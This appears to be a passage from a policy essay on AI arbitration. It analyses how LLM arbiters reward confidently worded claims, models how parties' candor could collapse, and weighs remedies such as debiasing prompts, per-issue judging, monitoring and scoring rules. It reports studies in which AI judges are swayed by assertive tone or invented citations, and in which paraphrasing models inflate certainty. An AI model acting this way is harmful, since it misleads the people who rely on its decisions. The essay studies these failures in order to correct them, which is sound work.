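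The arbiter's written reasons might not reveal the penalty for hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* examined models' explanations of their hiring decisions and found that the most common complaint was a lack of detail. The models made this complaint about 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the hedged and confident answers had equivalent content. The difference is modest and the sample is small. But if an arbiter reacted to "I think" and then called the evidence vague, Alder would struggle to show what had happened, and a human reviewer might see nothing wrong.

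People writing in a second language could sound more or less certain than they are. One manager may often add "I think" and "maybe" out of politeness, while another may sound blunter than she intends because she knows few English hedges. A model may also mistake clumsy phrasing for doubt, as may have happened with the Hindi sentences in Datta and Baitalik's pilot.

### Why represented parties may still do better

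Parties with lawyers do not necessarily hedge more. Lawyers write unqualified sentences that many laypeople would hesitate to write, both by convention and because they have a duty to argue persuasively. A layperson may be more likely to write "as far as I remember" in a statement about their own site. A lawyer can also confine a qualification to the one sentence that needs it, where a nervous manager might repeat it throughout. In the Supreme Court transcripts, advocates used less tentative language than the Justices. Núñez and colleagues think this may be because advocates polish their arguments beforehand.

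A party may also gain more from good advocacy than it loses by qualifying its claims. The stronger advocate in Suttle and Lillis's pairings typically gained 8 to 21 points over an even chance, while Alder is assumed to lose 10 points by hedging.

Some readers may trust a qualified claim more. Núñez and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's autobiography, in which he recalled that people accepted his opinions more readily once he learned to state them modestly. An experienced arbitrator might react the same way, but the experiments on AI judges show little sign of this effect.

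Drafting tools could remove much of the difference in wording that comes from habit. A manager who writes "I think" can easily get a firmer version from a language model, and so can her opponent. It is unclear how many parties do this. The tools can't remove differences that come from duty, such as an expert's obligation to state a range. And if a tool changes "the foreman told me the crew was ready" to "the crew was ready", the manager who signs the statement is vouching for something she did not see.

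## How candor norms weaken, and how to detect it

A candor norm is a rule or shared expectation that parties do not mislead the tribunal, including about how sure they are. Written rules are not enough to maintain it, since they allow most unqualified statements. The norm also depends on what a party expects to happen if it exaggerates and on what it believes other parties do. An honest party that keeps losing to rivals that sound more certain may eventually stop qualifying its claims, and each party that stops may make it easier for the next to do the same.

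### What keeps parties candid

If Alder's manager expects Birch's lawyer to question her at a hearing, she has a reason to qualify her written statement. A documents-only procedure removes that reason. Birch can still use its answer to point out an exaggeration, but nobody has to respond under questioning.

The threat of sanctions mostly remains under AI arbitration. A lawyer who knowingly makes a false statement still risks professional discipline. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI service, the AAA itself decides whether a party has complied, so the arbitrator reading Alder's brief does not make the final decision on whether Alder broke the rules.

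A lawyer's reputation matters less in AI arbitration. A judge who catches a local lawyer exaggerating may read that lawyer's next ten briefs more skeptically. The American Arbitration Association tells parties who their arbitrator is, so there is still a person who can remember a lawyer's exaggerations. But the AI system picks that person from a national roster, and a lawyer may rarely meet the same one twice. A model that starts every case afresh has no record of a lawyer's past exaggerations.

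Software could also make reputation count for more by comparing a party's statements across many cases, which no single arbitrator could do. If Alder told one arbiter that the late drawings caused the whole delay and told another that its labor agency did, a search would find the contradiction. An operator could also record how often each law firm's flat claims held up. The AAA would first have to change its rules, which let the arbiter consider only what the parties submit in the case at hand. Confidentiality would still limit what the arbiter could compare. A record based on past awards would also reflect any assertion advantage that influenced them.

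Finally, people accept a disadvantage more readily if they think that others accept it too. Private arbitration makes it hard to tell whether others do. Alder reads Birch's brief but not the briefs in other cases, so it judges what other parties do from a few disputes and its lawyers' impressions. If Alder wrongly believes that most parties exaggerate, that belief affects its own brief just as it would if it were true.

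### A model of a weakening norm

A small model with assumed numbers shows how this last influence can turn a gradual decline into a collapse. As before, overclaiming gains a party $5,000 and costs it $1,000 in expected sanctions, a net gain of $4,000. Breaking the norm also bothers each party as much as losing N(1 − x) dollars would, where x is the share of parties that overclaim and N is the amount for a party that overclaims alone. A party with an N of $10,000 would want at least $10,000 to overclaim alone, but only $5,000 if half of all parties did it. N varies across parties, spread evenly from $0 to $20,000.

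A party overclaims if N(1 − x) is below $4,000, which means that its N is below $4,000 ÷ (1 − x). Since N is spread evenly up to $20,000, the share of parties under that line is

$4,000 ÷ (1 − x) ÷ $20,000 = 0.2 ÷ (1 − x)

If nobody overclaims at first, 20% of parties find it worthwhile. Once they start, the line rises from $4,000 to $5,000 and the share to 25%. The next step brings it to about 27%, and the steps keep shrinking. The share settles where it equals the share of parties that find overclaiming worthwhile:

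x = 0.2 ÷ (1 − x), or x(1 − x) = 0.2

This has two solutions, about 28% and 72%. The lower one is stable because if a few more parties try overclaiming, most mind it too much and stop. The upper one is a tipping point, above which each party that starts overclaiming draws in more than one other, until all of them do it. That outcome is also stable, because 1 − x is then zero and nobody minds overclaiming.

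The product x(1 − x) is at most 0.25, when x is 50%. A stable mixed level therefore requires a net gain below $5,000, a quarter of $20,000. Adding back the $1,000 in sanctions gives a limit of $6,000, or 12% of the $50,000 at stake.

| Assertion advantage | Share that overclaims at the stable level | Share above which everyone follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 92% |
| 8 points | 18% | 82% |
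| 10 points | 28% | 72% |
| 11 points | 34% | 66% |
| Just under 12 points | nearly 50% | just over 50% |
| Above 12 points | no stable mixed level | everyone overclaims |

A collapse in candor can look like a leveling off while it is happening. Suppose the advantage rises from 10 to 13 points, and parties reconsider each year after seeing what others did the year before. The share that overclaims goes from 28% to 38%, 44%, 49%, 54%, 60%, 69%, 89% and then 100%. Growth slows for the first few years, so someone watching in the fourth year could reasonably conclude that the share would soon stop rising.

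A candor norm is harder to restore than to preserve. If everyone overclaims and the operator cuts the advantage of doing so back to 10 points, nobody stops, because each party still gains $4,000 and no longer minds overclaiming. The advantage would have to fall below 2 points, where the gain is less than the expected sanction. Otherwise, more than 28% of parties would have to stop at about the same time and trust each other not to start again.

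These results depend on the assumed spread of N. If N ran up to $40,000, only 11% of parties would overclaim at a 10-point advantage, and the stable level would last until the advantage reached 22 points. If N stopped at $10,000, everyone would overclaim at 10 points. The model also assumes that every party's reluctance disappears once enough others overclaim. This is doubtful, because some people dislike misleading others whatever anyone else does. If a quarter of parties never overclaimed, then at a 10-point advantage the share who overclaim would settle at 18%, and there would be no tipping point.

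### What the record of human tribunals suggests

Human tribunals are a reason to doubt that rewarding confidence destroys candor. Confident speakers probably sway judges and juries at least somewhat, yet courts still rely on what lawyers tell them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes invented citations as rare before language models. It reports that citation-checking software found more than ten mistakes already present in the original text of excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. Those it lists are mostly slips, such as a misspelled case name or a wrong page number.

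The lawyers in those appeals could have gained a lot by inventing a helpful precedent, so their restraint is some evidence that the candor norm held. But claims about how sure a party is are harder to check than citations, and the norm may have weakened long ago for those claims. Lawyers conventionally state their claims without hedging, and experienced readers discount them. This looks a lot like language inflation, an equilibrium in which nearly everyone claims more than is true. If so, human courts have lived with inflated argument for a long time while lawyers stayed mostly honest about documents and precedents. An AI arbiter would disturb that arrangement if it discounted unhedged claims less than an experienced judge does.

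### Sanctions for citations invented by AI

Since 2023, courts have had to enforce candor about citations on a much larger scale. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by an AI system, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026. By October it had 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). In Britain, a barrister's separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 on October 28 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

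More than two-thirds of Charlotin's entries come from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) gives the totals for all parties, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries that involve lawyers.

| US entries in Charlotin's database | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All parties | 526 | 574 (January to June) |
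| Involving a lawyer | 207 | 361 (to mid-October) |

The rise does not show that lawyers have become less honest. Many of these filers probably did not know that the citations were false. A Louisiana lawyer fined $1,000 had believed that the AI system's output was accurate, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The figures are also counts, not rates, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Liu and colleagues observe that cases kept growing despite heavier sanctions, but the use of AI grew as well, and the sanctions may have prevented many other cases.

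The penalties give some idea of what a party risks. Of the 587 US entries that Vaquill counts as involving a lawyer, only 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. In a New York trademark case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer kept filing false citations despite warnings. The judge then entered judgment against the client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

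Alder would need a one-in-three chance of paying the $3,000 median to face the $1,000 expected sanction assumed above. That chance seems far too high for overstated certainty, since only 27% of the lawyers' cases involving invented material record any payment, even though a court had caught the problem in all of them. If the expected sanction were close to zero, a 10-point advantage would be worth nearly the full $5,000 to Alder, which is the limit for a stable mixed level in the model. Fear of discipline or embarrassment would offset some of that advantage, but neither has a known dollar value.

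Reputation has worked as a check in some of these cases but not in others. Charlotin told AFP, in an interview carried by The Straits Times, that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such an episode, but that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Appeals courts have also tied penalties to what lawyers did once someone noticed the problem. In a case described by Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The court could take her candor into account because it had asked her for an explanation. An arbiter has less opportunity to ask for one when the procedure allows only a fixed set of written submissions.

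Institutions have also responded by proposing stricter rules. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed changing its candor rule to make lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations. These proposals are evidence that candor norms don't only weaken, because a visible breach led people to try to strengthen them. However, the proposals address citations, and overstated certainty is unlikely to cause a comparable scandal.

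### Why overstated certainty is harder to catch

Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. If the case does not exist, the filing is wrong whatever the lawyer believed. Liu and colleagues put false citations into excerpts from real briefs and gave five language models search tools to find them. All the models except the small Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases.

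Detecting a misrepresented case, one that is real but does not support the point a party cites it for, takes more work. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involve this error. GPT-5, the best at finding errors in Liu and colleagues' test, caught 83% of misrepresented cases, and weaker models caught around half. But only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged, across all types of error, contained an error. Liu and colleagues call misrepresentation the hardest type to detect, although GPT-5 did worse at detecting wrong page numbers (free databases often lack page numbers).

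Demir's own experiment suggests one reason why such checks fail. Models had to fill in the missing description of a cited case in 5,314 passages from US court opinions by choosing from a list. They could also answer "none of these", which was the correct answer for 1,670 passages. Six ordinary language models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right description was listed.

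A checker can't detect overstated certainty by looking up whether a claim was true, because overclaiming depends on what Alder's managers believed. The judge in the New York trademark case faced a similar difficulty, because she had to find subjective bad faith to impose sanctions on her own initiative. But she had three defective filings, a warning the lawyer had ignored and his answers under oath, while an arbiter would have only one brief from Alder. The arbiter's best evidence would be a contradiction, such as an internal Alder email that gives lower odds than its brief implies, or a claim that Alder qualified in one case and stated flatly in another.

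Secrecy adds to the difficulty. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses parties who offer a language model's output to a court, and argues that sanctions for fabricated outputs must be "severe and visible". In the model above, visibility matters because a party's reluctance depends on what it thinks others do. A sanction in a private arbitration may deter the sanctioned party without reassuring others that the norm still holds.

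### What to monitor

The American Arbitration Association says its AI arbitrator's performance is "continuously monitored rather than assumed", and has a committee that oversees the model's outputs. To detect a weakening candor norm, an operator would also have to monitor what the parties write.

The simplest measure is the share of claims that are hedged. It should cover only contested claims that the documents cannot settle, such as what caused a delay, because a party has no reason to hedge a documented delivery date. Counting per claim works better than counting per word, since AI drafting tools may make briefs longer. People should check a sample by hand, because a word search for hedges also picks up phrases that express no doubt.

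Even a large change takes many cases to detect. If 40% of such claims carry a hedge in one year and 30% in the next, a tester needs about 360 claims from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, assuming every claim comes from a different brief. But claims in the same brief resemble each other. With four claims per brief and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the tester needs about 680 claims a year, from 170 briefs in 85 two-party cases. A new service may not have that many cases in its early years, which are the best time to act according to the model.

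Parties may hedge less because they have better evidence, which would be harmless, so the operator should also compare stated certainty with what later proves true. If parties are overclaiming, a smaller share of their unhedged claims will prove true, a decline that better evidence would not produce. Suppose half of all claims are well supported and prove true 95% of the time, while the other half are doubtful and prove true 60% of the time. If parties hedge every doubtful claim, 95% of the unhedged claims prove true. That share falls to 87% if they state 28% of the doubtful claims without hedging, and to about 78% if they stop hedging altogether.

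The award is a poor guide to which claims were true, because an arbiter that favors claims stated without qualification will uphold more of them and make the parties who wrote them look well calibrated. The operator needs findings that the wording could not have influenced, such as those from a document found later or from an expert who examined the site records without reading the briefs. Such findings will be available for only some claims, and those claims probably won't be typical.

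Operators should also compare results for parties with and without lawyers. A change in the gap is more informative than its size, which reveals little because lawyers improve a case in many ways. The change is particularly informative if parties who hedge start to lose more often while the quality of their exhibits stays the same. Operators should break down enforcement data the same way. By Vaquill's count, people without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database. They often lack the databases needed to check citations, so Liu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions could drive them away from AI tools.

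The most informative and most expensive measure is a yearly review of a random sample of finished cases. The operator would have two experienced arbitrators decide each case separately from the original papers, without seeing the AI's draft or the award. How often the two disagree shows how much decisions vary without the AI. If the official awards favor the side that hedges less more often than these arbitrators do, the AI system is the likely reason. If the rates match, the arbitrators may have the same preference, which a test with matched case files could reveal.

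The law firm Travers Smith suggests telling parties whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. This would take little extra work because the operator should already have the information. Knowing whether reviewers correct the AI's drafts in favor of the party that hedged would help, but a reviewer who has read a persuasive draft is not an independent check on it.

### Other reasons the measures might change

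If cautious companies decide that the American Arbitration Association's voluntary AI service treats them badly and stop using it, the remaining briefs will contain fewer hedges even though no party has changed how it writes. The service's move into commercial cases could also change how much hedging appears, because those cases may call for more or less of it. Following the same companies and law firms over time, within one type of dispute, would remove much of these effects. The analysis should still include companies that leave, because their departure may be an early sign of the problem.

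Settlement also affects which disputes reach an arbiter. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in a 1984 article, cited in *Generative Gap Filling*, that parties tend to settle clear cases and litigate close ones, so win rates can stay near half even when the law or the court changes. If parties know that an arbiter favors flat claims, a party with a heavily qualified case may settle for less than it deserves. Win rates would not show this harm because it occurs in the settlement.

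AI drafting may be the hardest influence to separate from the arbiter's. A law firm that adopts a new drafting tool may file briefs with fewer hedges, or with more, because of how that model writes, even if no one at the firm was thinking about the arbiter. Rules that make lawyers label AI-assisted filings may not help much. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, expects such labels to become useless because nearly every document will need one, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

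Comparing AI-led cases with traditional documents-only cases that the same law firms file over the same period helps more. Suppose the share of claims with a hedge falls from 40% to 30% in the AI-led cases and from 40% to 33% in the traditional ones. The firms probably use the same drafting tools for both, so the AI arbiter could account for about 3 of the 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take far more than 85 cases a year. The comparison could also understate the arbiter's effect, because a firm that removes hedges from its templates to suit an AI arbiter may use the same templates for human arbiters.

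## Designing a procedure that does not punish qualified claims

An operator that finds an assertion advantage can try to remove it from the arbiter or make exaggeration expensive. Correcting the arbiter is cheaper and places no burden on honest parties, so a designer should try that first. With the $1,000 expected sanction assumed for Alder and Birch, the advantage has to fall from 10 points to below 2 before overclaiming stops being profitable. No one has published a test of any of these remedies in real AI-decided cases. Experiments with models that grade short texts give some support for correcting the arbiter, while support for the other remedies comes mostly from economic theory.

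### Judging each issue on its own

GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred flat answers only when it compared two answers, so the simplest change is to stop the arbiter from weighing one brief against the other. It would instead take one question at a time, such as whether the crew could have started on Monday, and ask whether the record proves Alder's answer. The AI judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also assess one criterion at a time, because earlier research recommends this to protect against halo effects, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. Alder can document the delivery date but not its account of the crew, and judging the two separately makes its confident account of the date less likely to lend weight to its account of the crew.

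Scoring each party's case separately gives a coarser judgment than comparing the two. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges estimated from descriptions how well a software agent would perform. Both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored each one. The stronger judge gave so many extreme scores that half of the pairs were tied, against 2.7% when it ranked them. In a civil claim, the party with the burden of proof loses if there is a tie. That result is correct in law when the evidence is exactly balanced, but an arbiter that scores coarsely would find balance too often, and too many claimants would lose.

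The questions put to an arbiter also affect how much it rewards confidence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking which response better satisfies named criteria, because scoring the components reduces the influence of confident wrong answers. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that criteria could instead increase the influence of an assertive tone. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, one of them rewritten to sound more assertive. When the models were simply told to pick the better summary, their choices shifted 4 to 11 percentage points toward the assertive one. When they had to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, the shift grew to 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earned extra credit under headings such as fluency. An arbiter's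 questions should therefore be about the facts Alder has to prove, and never about the quality of its submission.

In that experiment, the shift toward the assertive summary fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judge had to commit to its evidence before forming a preference. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone before ranking them. An arbiter could do the same by listing the exhibits that bear on each issue before it reads either side's argument.

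Those 0 to 2 points would meet the target for Alder and Birch, but they make the method look better than it is. Judges that locked their evidence declared a tie for 82% to 94% of pairs with equal content, while judges with the plain instruction almost never did. A judge that declares a tie shows no preference for the assertive summary, but an arbiter has to decide who gets the $50,000. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

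### Telling the arbiter to ignore tone

An instruction to the judge is easy to add. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 500 factual questions, each with a wrong answer rewritten to sound certain and a right answer rewritten to sound unsure. The standard prompt already included instructions to be objective and avoid bias. The new one described the tendency to favor confident answers and included an instruction not to penalize phrases such as "I think". In a separate method, the judge reviewed its first decision for bias and then decided again. In a parallel test, the wrong answers had invented academic citations instead of a confident tone.

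| Share of right answers chosen | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone, standard prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Confident tone, with the warning | 96.0% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| Confident tone, after self-review | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| False citations, standard prompt | 71.2% | 51.0% | 78.8% |
| False citations, with the warning | 82.8% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
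| False citations, after self-review | 82.4% | 65.6% | 84.4% |

The warning removed about half of the errors that two of the judges made when tone was used to mislead them, and Opus 4.6 made hardly any even without it. This is encouraging, but the questions had known answers, and a judge that can answer a question correctly has little need to rely on tone. The accuracies also cover only the reworded answers, so they don't separate mistakes caused by tone from those caused by ignorance. Some of the rewording may also have been weak. In the one example that Yin and colleagues print for the confidence test, the supposedly hedged answer contains no hedge.

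False citations misled all three judges far more than tone did. Some of that difference may come from hedging, since at least one right answer in the citation test ends with "not totally sure though". A party that can no longer gain by sounding sure might instead try to appear authoritative, for instance by attaching a consultant's report that adds little.

Instructions did less where there was no right answer to look up. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* tested three corrections on its job interviews. An instruction to disregard hedging cut the average gap between the scores of confident and hedged answers by 11%. Adding worked examples and requiring reasoning raised the reduction to 23%. The study reports a 66% reduction from fine-tuning, which means further training of the model itself, but it could not fine-tune the two largest models, one of which had by far the biggest gap.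 For the five models it did train, the gap fell from 0.551 to 0.228 points, or about 59%.

If Alder's 10-point advantage shrank in the same proportions, it would be 8.9 points after the instruction, 7.7 with examples and reasoning, and 4.1 after fine-tuning. Overclaiming would still help in every case. Some models also got worse, even though the average improved. The instruction widened the gap for OLMoE by 12%, and the examples and reasoning widened it for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. An operator has to repeat the matched-file test after each correction to find out whether its own model got worse.

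Fine-tuning can also fail in a way that does not show up in the gap. The training objective in that study rewarded a model for giving the hedged and confident versions the same score, but not for scoring either one correctly. A model that gave every candidate the same score would have had no gap. Testers could detect an arbiter that had learned to do this by checking its scores on the files in which the evidence clearly favors one side.

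Newer models still need the corrections. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges. The median language model from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o. These figures are averages over many biases, so the figure for tone alone could be higher or lower.

Even when tone has no influence, something other than the merits can still sway an arbiter. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations moved AI judges of images about as far as deliberate persuasion did. Alder could still win with an account of its crew that was calm, fully qualified and mistaken.

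### Converting submissions to a common form

An operator could instead have a model rewrite both briefs in the same neutral style to hide differences in tone from the arbiter. But models often change the stated certainty of claims when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences, which should preserve their meaning. For scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and the rate reached 75% when the models rewrote the findings as news. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one radiology report, the original gave a lung disease as one possible explanation, but the paraphrase presented it as the only one.

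The changes can accumulate. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters for an arbiter that summarizes a brief, analyzes the summary and then drafts from the analysis. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem without ending it. Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, made it worse, and an operator might well choose that setting to make decisions repeatable. (The percentages are rough. Belem and colleagues used a model to judge which text sounded surer, and the human raters they recruited agreed with each other only weakly.)

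This inflation might even help Alder, because it would bring Alder's hedged brief closer to Birch's unhedged one. But it would affect only some sentences, and it would attribute to Alder claims that Alder did not make. An expert whose estimate of "six to nine days" became "nine days" would have good reason to object.

Even a converter that removed hedges perfectly would discard information. In the earlier monitoring example, half of the claims are of a kind that proves true 95% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that proves true 60% of the time. An arbiter can tell the two kinds apart if the hedges are honest. Without the hedges, every claim looks 77.5% likely to be true, which also hurts the parties with the strongest claims. A better converter would delete only stock or habitual phrases like "I think", and keep ranges, alternative causes and gaps in a witness's knowledge. Someone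 would still have to decide which hedges to keep, because "to our knowledge" can be a stock phrase or a real limit on what the witness knows.

Having the parties fill in a form avoids the rewriting. For each disputed issue, the form could ask for the supporting exhibit, the lowest and highest number of days of delay the party considers realistic, and the cause it finds most plausible after the one it claims. Every party then has to state some doubt, so expressing it no longer sets a party apart. A party can still give too narrow a range, but the arbiter can check a number against the records more easily than an adverb like "clearly".

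### Questioning the parties

If corrections to the arbiter are not enough, the procedure can test the parties' claims. Common-law trials do this through cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) shows that cross-examination can make decisions worse unless the witness's own side may then ask further questions, known as redirect examination.

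In the model, two parties pay to search for evidence, which may be one document or two. If a second document exists, it settles the dispute. No one can forge documents, but a party that finds both can submit only the helpful one. The arbitrator cannot tell whether a second document exists, and the cross-examiner tries to show that the party is hiding one. The cross-examiner's questions are imperfect, so some honest parties fail them.

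A hypothetical example shows why this gains nothing by itself. Suppose 100 claimants each submit one favorable document and 70 of them deserve to win. Without questioning, the arbitrator finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. The respondents' lawyers want as many claimants as possible to fail under questioning, but the arbitrator will rule against those who fail only if at least half of them deserve to lose. The lawyers therefore choose questions that 25 undeserving and 25 deserving claimants fail. Five undeserving claimants still win and 25 deserving ones now lose, so the arbitrator still makes 30 mistakes. If redirect examination then persuaded the arbitrator to find for 20 of the deserving claimants who had failed and 8 of the undeserving, the total would fall to 18.

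Questioning also discourages the search for evidence. A claimant has less reason to pay for a scheduling expert if it may lose anyway under cross-examination, and so does a respondent if it can rely on cross-examination instead. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that cross-examination alone leaves the arbitrator less well informed than no questioning. With redirect, the parties' questions extract as much information from the evidence as the model allows, but the parties still have less reason to look for evidence, so the arbitrator could end up better or worse informed than with no questioning.

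The model covers hidden documents, not tone, but the danger in it looks worse for hedged claims. If Birch asks, "You cannot rule out the weather, can you?", Alder has to agree if it is honest, but may say it can if it overclaims. An honest Alder needs a chance to explain why the weather is unlikely to matter. The American Arbitration Association's written procedure provides one because Alder, as the claimant, replies after Birch has attacked its account. But if Alder's reply attacks Birch's account, Birch cannot respond. Allowing the respondent a short final answer would fix that.

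Fluet and Lanzi treat questions from the court as a substitute for redirect, and an AI arbiter could ask them cheaply. It might send both sides the same written questions: what the crew would have done on Monday if it had had the drawings, which record shows this, and what evidence would change the party's estimate. This would add a few days and require a change to the AAA's rules. It would fail if lawyers or drafting tools wrote the answers, since polished answers would recreate the problem. A live examination would produce less rehearsed answers, but voice and manner could then sway the decision, and the examination would use up much of the saving that led the parties to choose a documents-only procedure.

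### Choosing cases for human review

Human reviewers have limited time, so the system should send them the doubtful decisions. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method for finding these. The judge reads each pair in both orders and each time gives its probability of preferring a particular side. The method averages the two probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.69 when the average is 50%. If an arbiter gave Alder an 80% chance when it read Alder's brief first and 40% when it read it second, the average would be 60% and the entropy 0.67, close to the maximum. If it gave Alder 95% in both orders, the entropy would be 0.20. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* likewise recommends a tie or human review whenever the order changes the result.

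Reading the briefs in both orders catches sensitivity to order but would miss the assertion advantage, because an arbiter that favors the more flatly stated brief will favor it in either order and look certain both times. To find cases decided by tone, the operator would also have to run the file with Birch's claims hedged and Alder's stated flatly. If the winner changes, a person should decide the case from the original papers before reading the draft. Testing both versions in both orders takes four readings per case. The rewriting would need care because models often change more than they should.

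### Making the arbiter pick one side's figure

Final-offer arbitration is meant to discourage exaggeration by having each side name a figure and requiring the arbitrator to choose one of the two. The usual argument for it is that an arbitrator who can compromise encourages both sides to start from extremes, whereas one who can't will reject the less reasonable figure. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) tests this argument in a model where both parties know the true amount, larger exaggerations cost more, and the arbitrator understands the parties' motives.

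The parties need not be equally free to exaggerate. Suppose the true delay is six days and that exaggerating by one day costs Birch the value of half a day, but costs Alder, which has cautious lawyers, the value of two days. The formulas then give these results:

| | Arbitrator may award any figure between the claims | Arbitrator must pick one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alder claims | 6.17 days | 6.20 days |
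| Birch concedes | 5.67 days | 5.80 days |
| Award | 6 days | 6.20 days in 80% of cases, 5.80 in 20% |
| Cost of exaggeration, both parties | value of 0.11 days | value of 0.10 days |

Choosing one party's claim slightly reduces spending on exaggeration, but it adds error because neither claim is right. The formulas imply that the saving is at most half of the spending, and is zero when the parties are equally able to exaggerate, as Alder and Birch are in the main example. Fluet and Gabuthy therefore prefer conventional arbitration when the parties are similar or when accuracy matters a great deal.

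The rule's one attraction for honest parties is that the average award in the table, 6.12 days, favors Alder, the side that finds it harder to exaggerate. A party under strict duties of candor would gain from such a bias.

That benefit depends on an arbitrator who can infer the truth from the two claims. An AI arbiter that reads claims more naively may pick whichever figure is stated more firmly. The rule also requires it to compare the two offers side by side, the format in which hedged answers did worst. The rule helps only with amounts, because the arbiter already has to choose between two sides on whether the drawings caused the delay at all. Final offers suit disputes in which the parties agree on liability but differ over an amount that the arbiter can roughly check against the records.

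### Punishing exposed exaggeration

The remaining way to deter overclaiming is to penalize it. In the game where Alder and Birch choose between hedging and full certainty, dropping the hedges is worth $5,000. If the procedure exposes 5% of overclaims, the sanction has to exceed $100,000, twice the sum in dispute, to outweigh that gain. If it exposes 20%, the sanction has to exceed $25,000.

If the procedure also wrongly punishes 2% of honest parties, exaggerating adds only 3 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the sanction has to exceed about $167,000 to deter it. Honest parties would then lose more than $3,300 each on average. The median payment in the American court cases over AI-invented citations was $3,000, so sanctions that large seem unrealistic for a small claim. Sanctions make more sense for the rare exaggeration that a document proves, such as a consultant's "probable"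 changed to "confirmed" in a brief.

### Charging parties by a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule avoids the need to prove what a party believed. Each party states a probability m that its claim is true. If the claim later proves true, it pays F(1 − m)², and if the claim proves false, it pays Fm², where F is a sum of money that the operator sets. For a party with credence p, the average charge is

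F[p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m²] = F(m − p)² + Fp(1 − p)

The term F(m − p)² is zero when the party states its true credence and grows as the stated credence moves away from the true one, so the party expects to lose least by reporting honestly. This is the quadratic scoring rule, also called the Brier score.

The arbiter may still reward certainty, however. The charge for exaggerating is the cost k(m − p)² from the one-party calculation with F in place of k, so a party now inflates its claim by Sb ÷ (2F). With the original assertion advantage, Sb is $12,500, and F must be $125,000 to hold inflation to 5 points. Honest parties also pay the other term, Fp(1 − p). An honest Alder with a credence of 60% would pay $20,000 if its claim proved true and $45,000 if it proved false, or $30,000 on average. Its claim is worth only $25,000 on average, so it would do better not to file.

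| Arbiter's reward for certainty (Sb) | F | Inflation | Average charge to an honest party that is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | $31,250 | 20 points | $7,500 |
| $12,500 | $62,500 | 10 points | $15,000 |
| $12,500 | $125,000 | 5 points | $30,000 |
| $2,500 | $12,500 | 10 points | $3,000 |
| $2,500 | $25,000 | 5 points | $6,000 |

Cutting the arbiter's reward to a fifth lowers the assertion advantage to 2 points and cuts the necessary charge to a fifth as well. This is the main reason to correct the arbiter before setting charges for what the parties write.

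A fixed rebate, paid to every party whatever it states, could return the money without changing which statement is best for each party. But a rebate of $30,000 would attract very weak claims. A claimant with a credence of 1% in its claim could file, state 1%, pay about $1,240 on average and keep the rest of the rebate.

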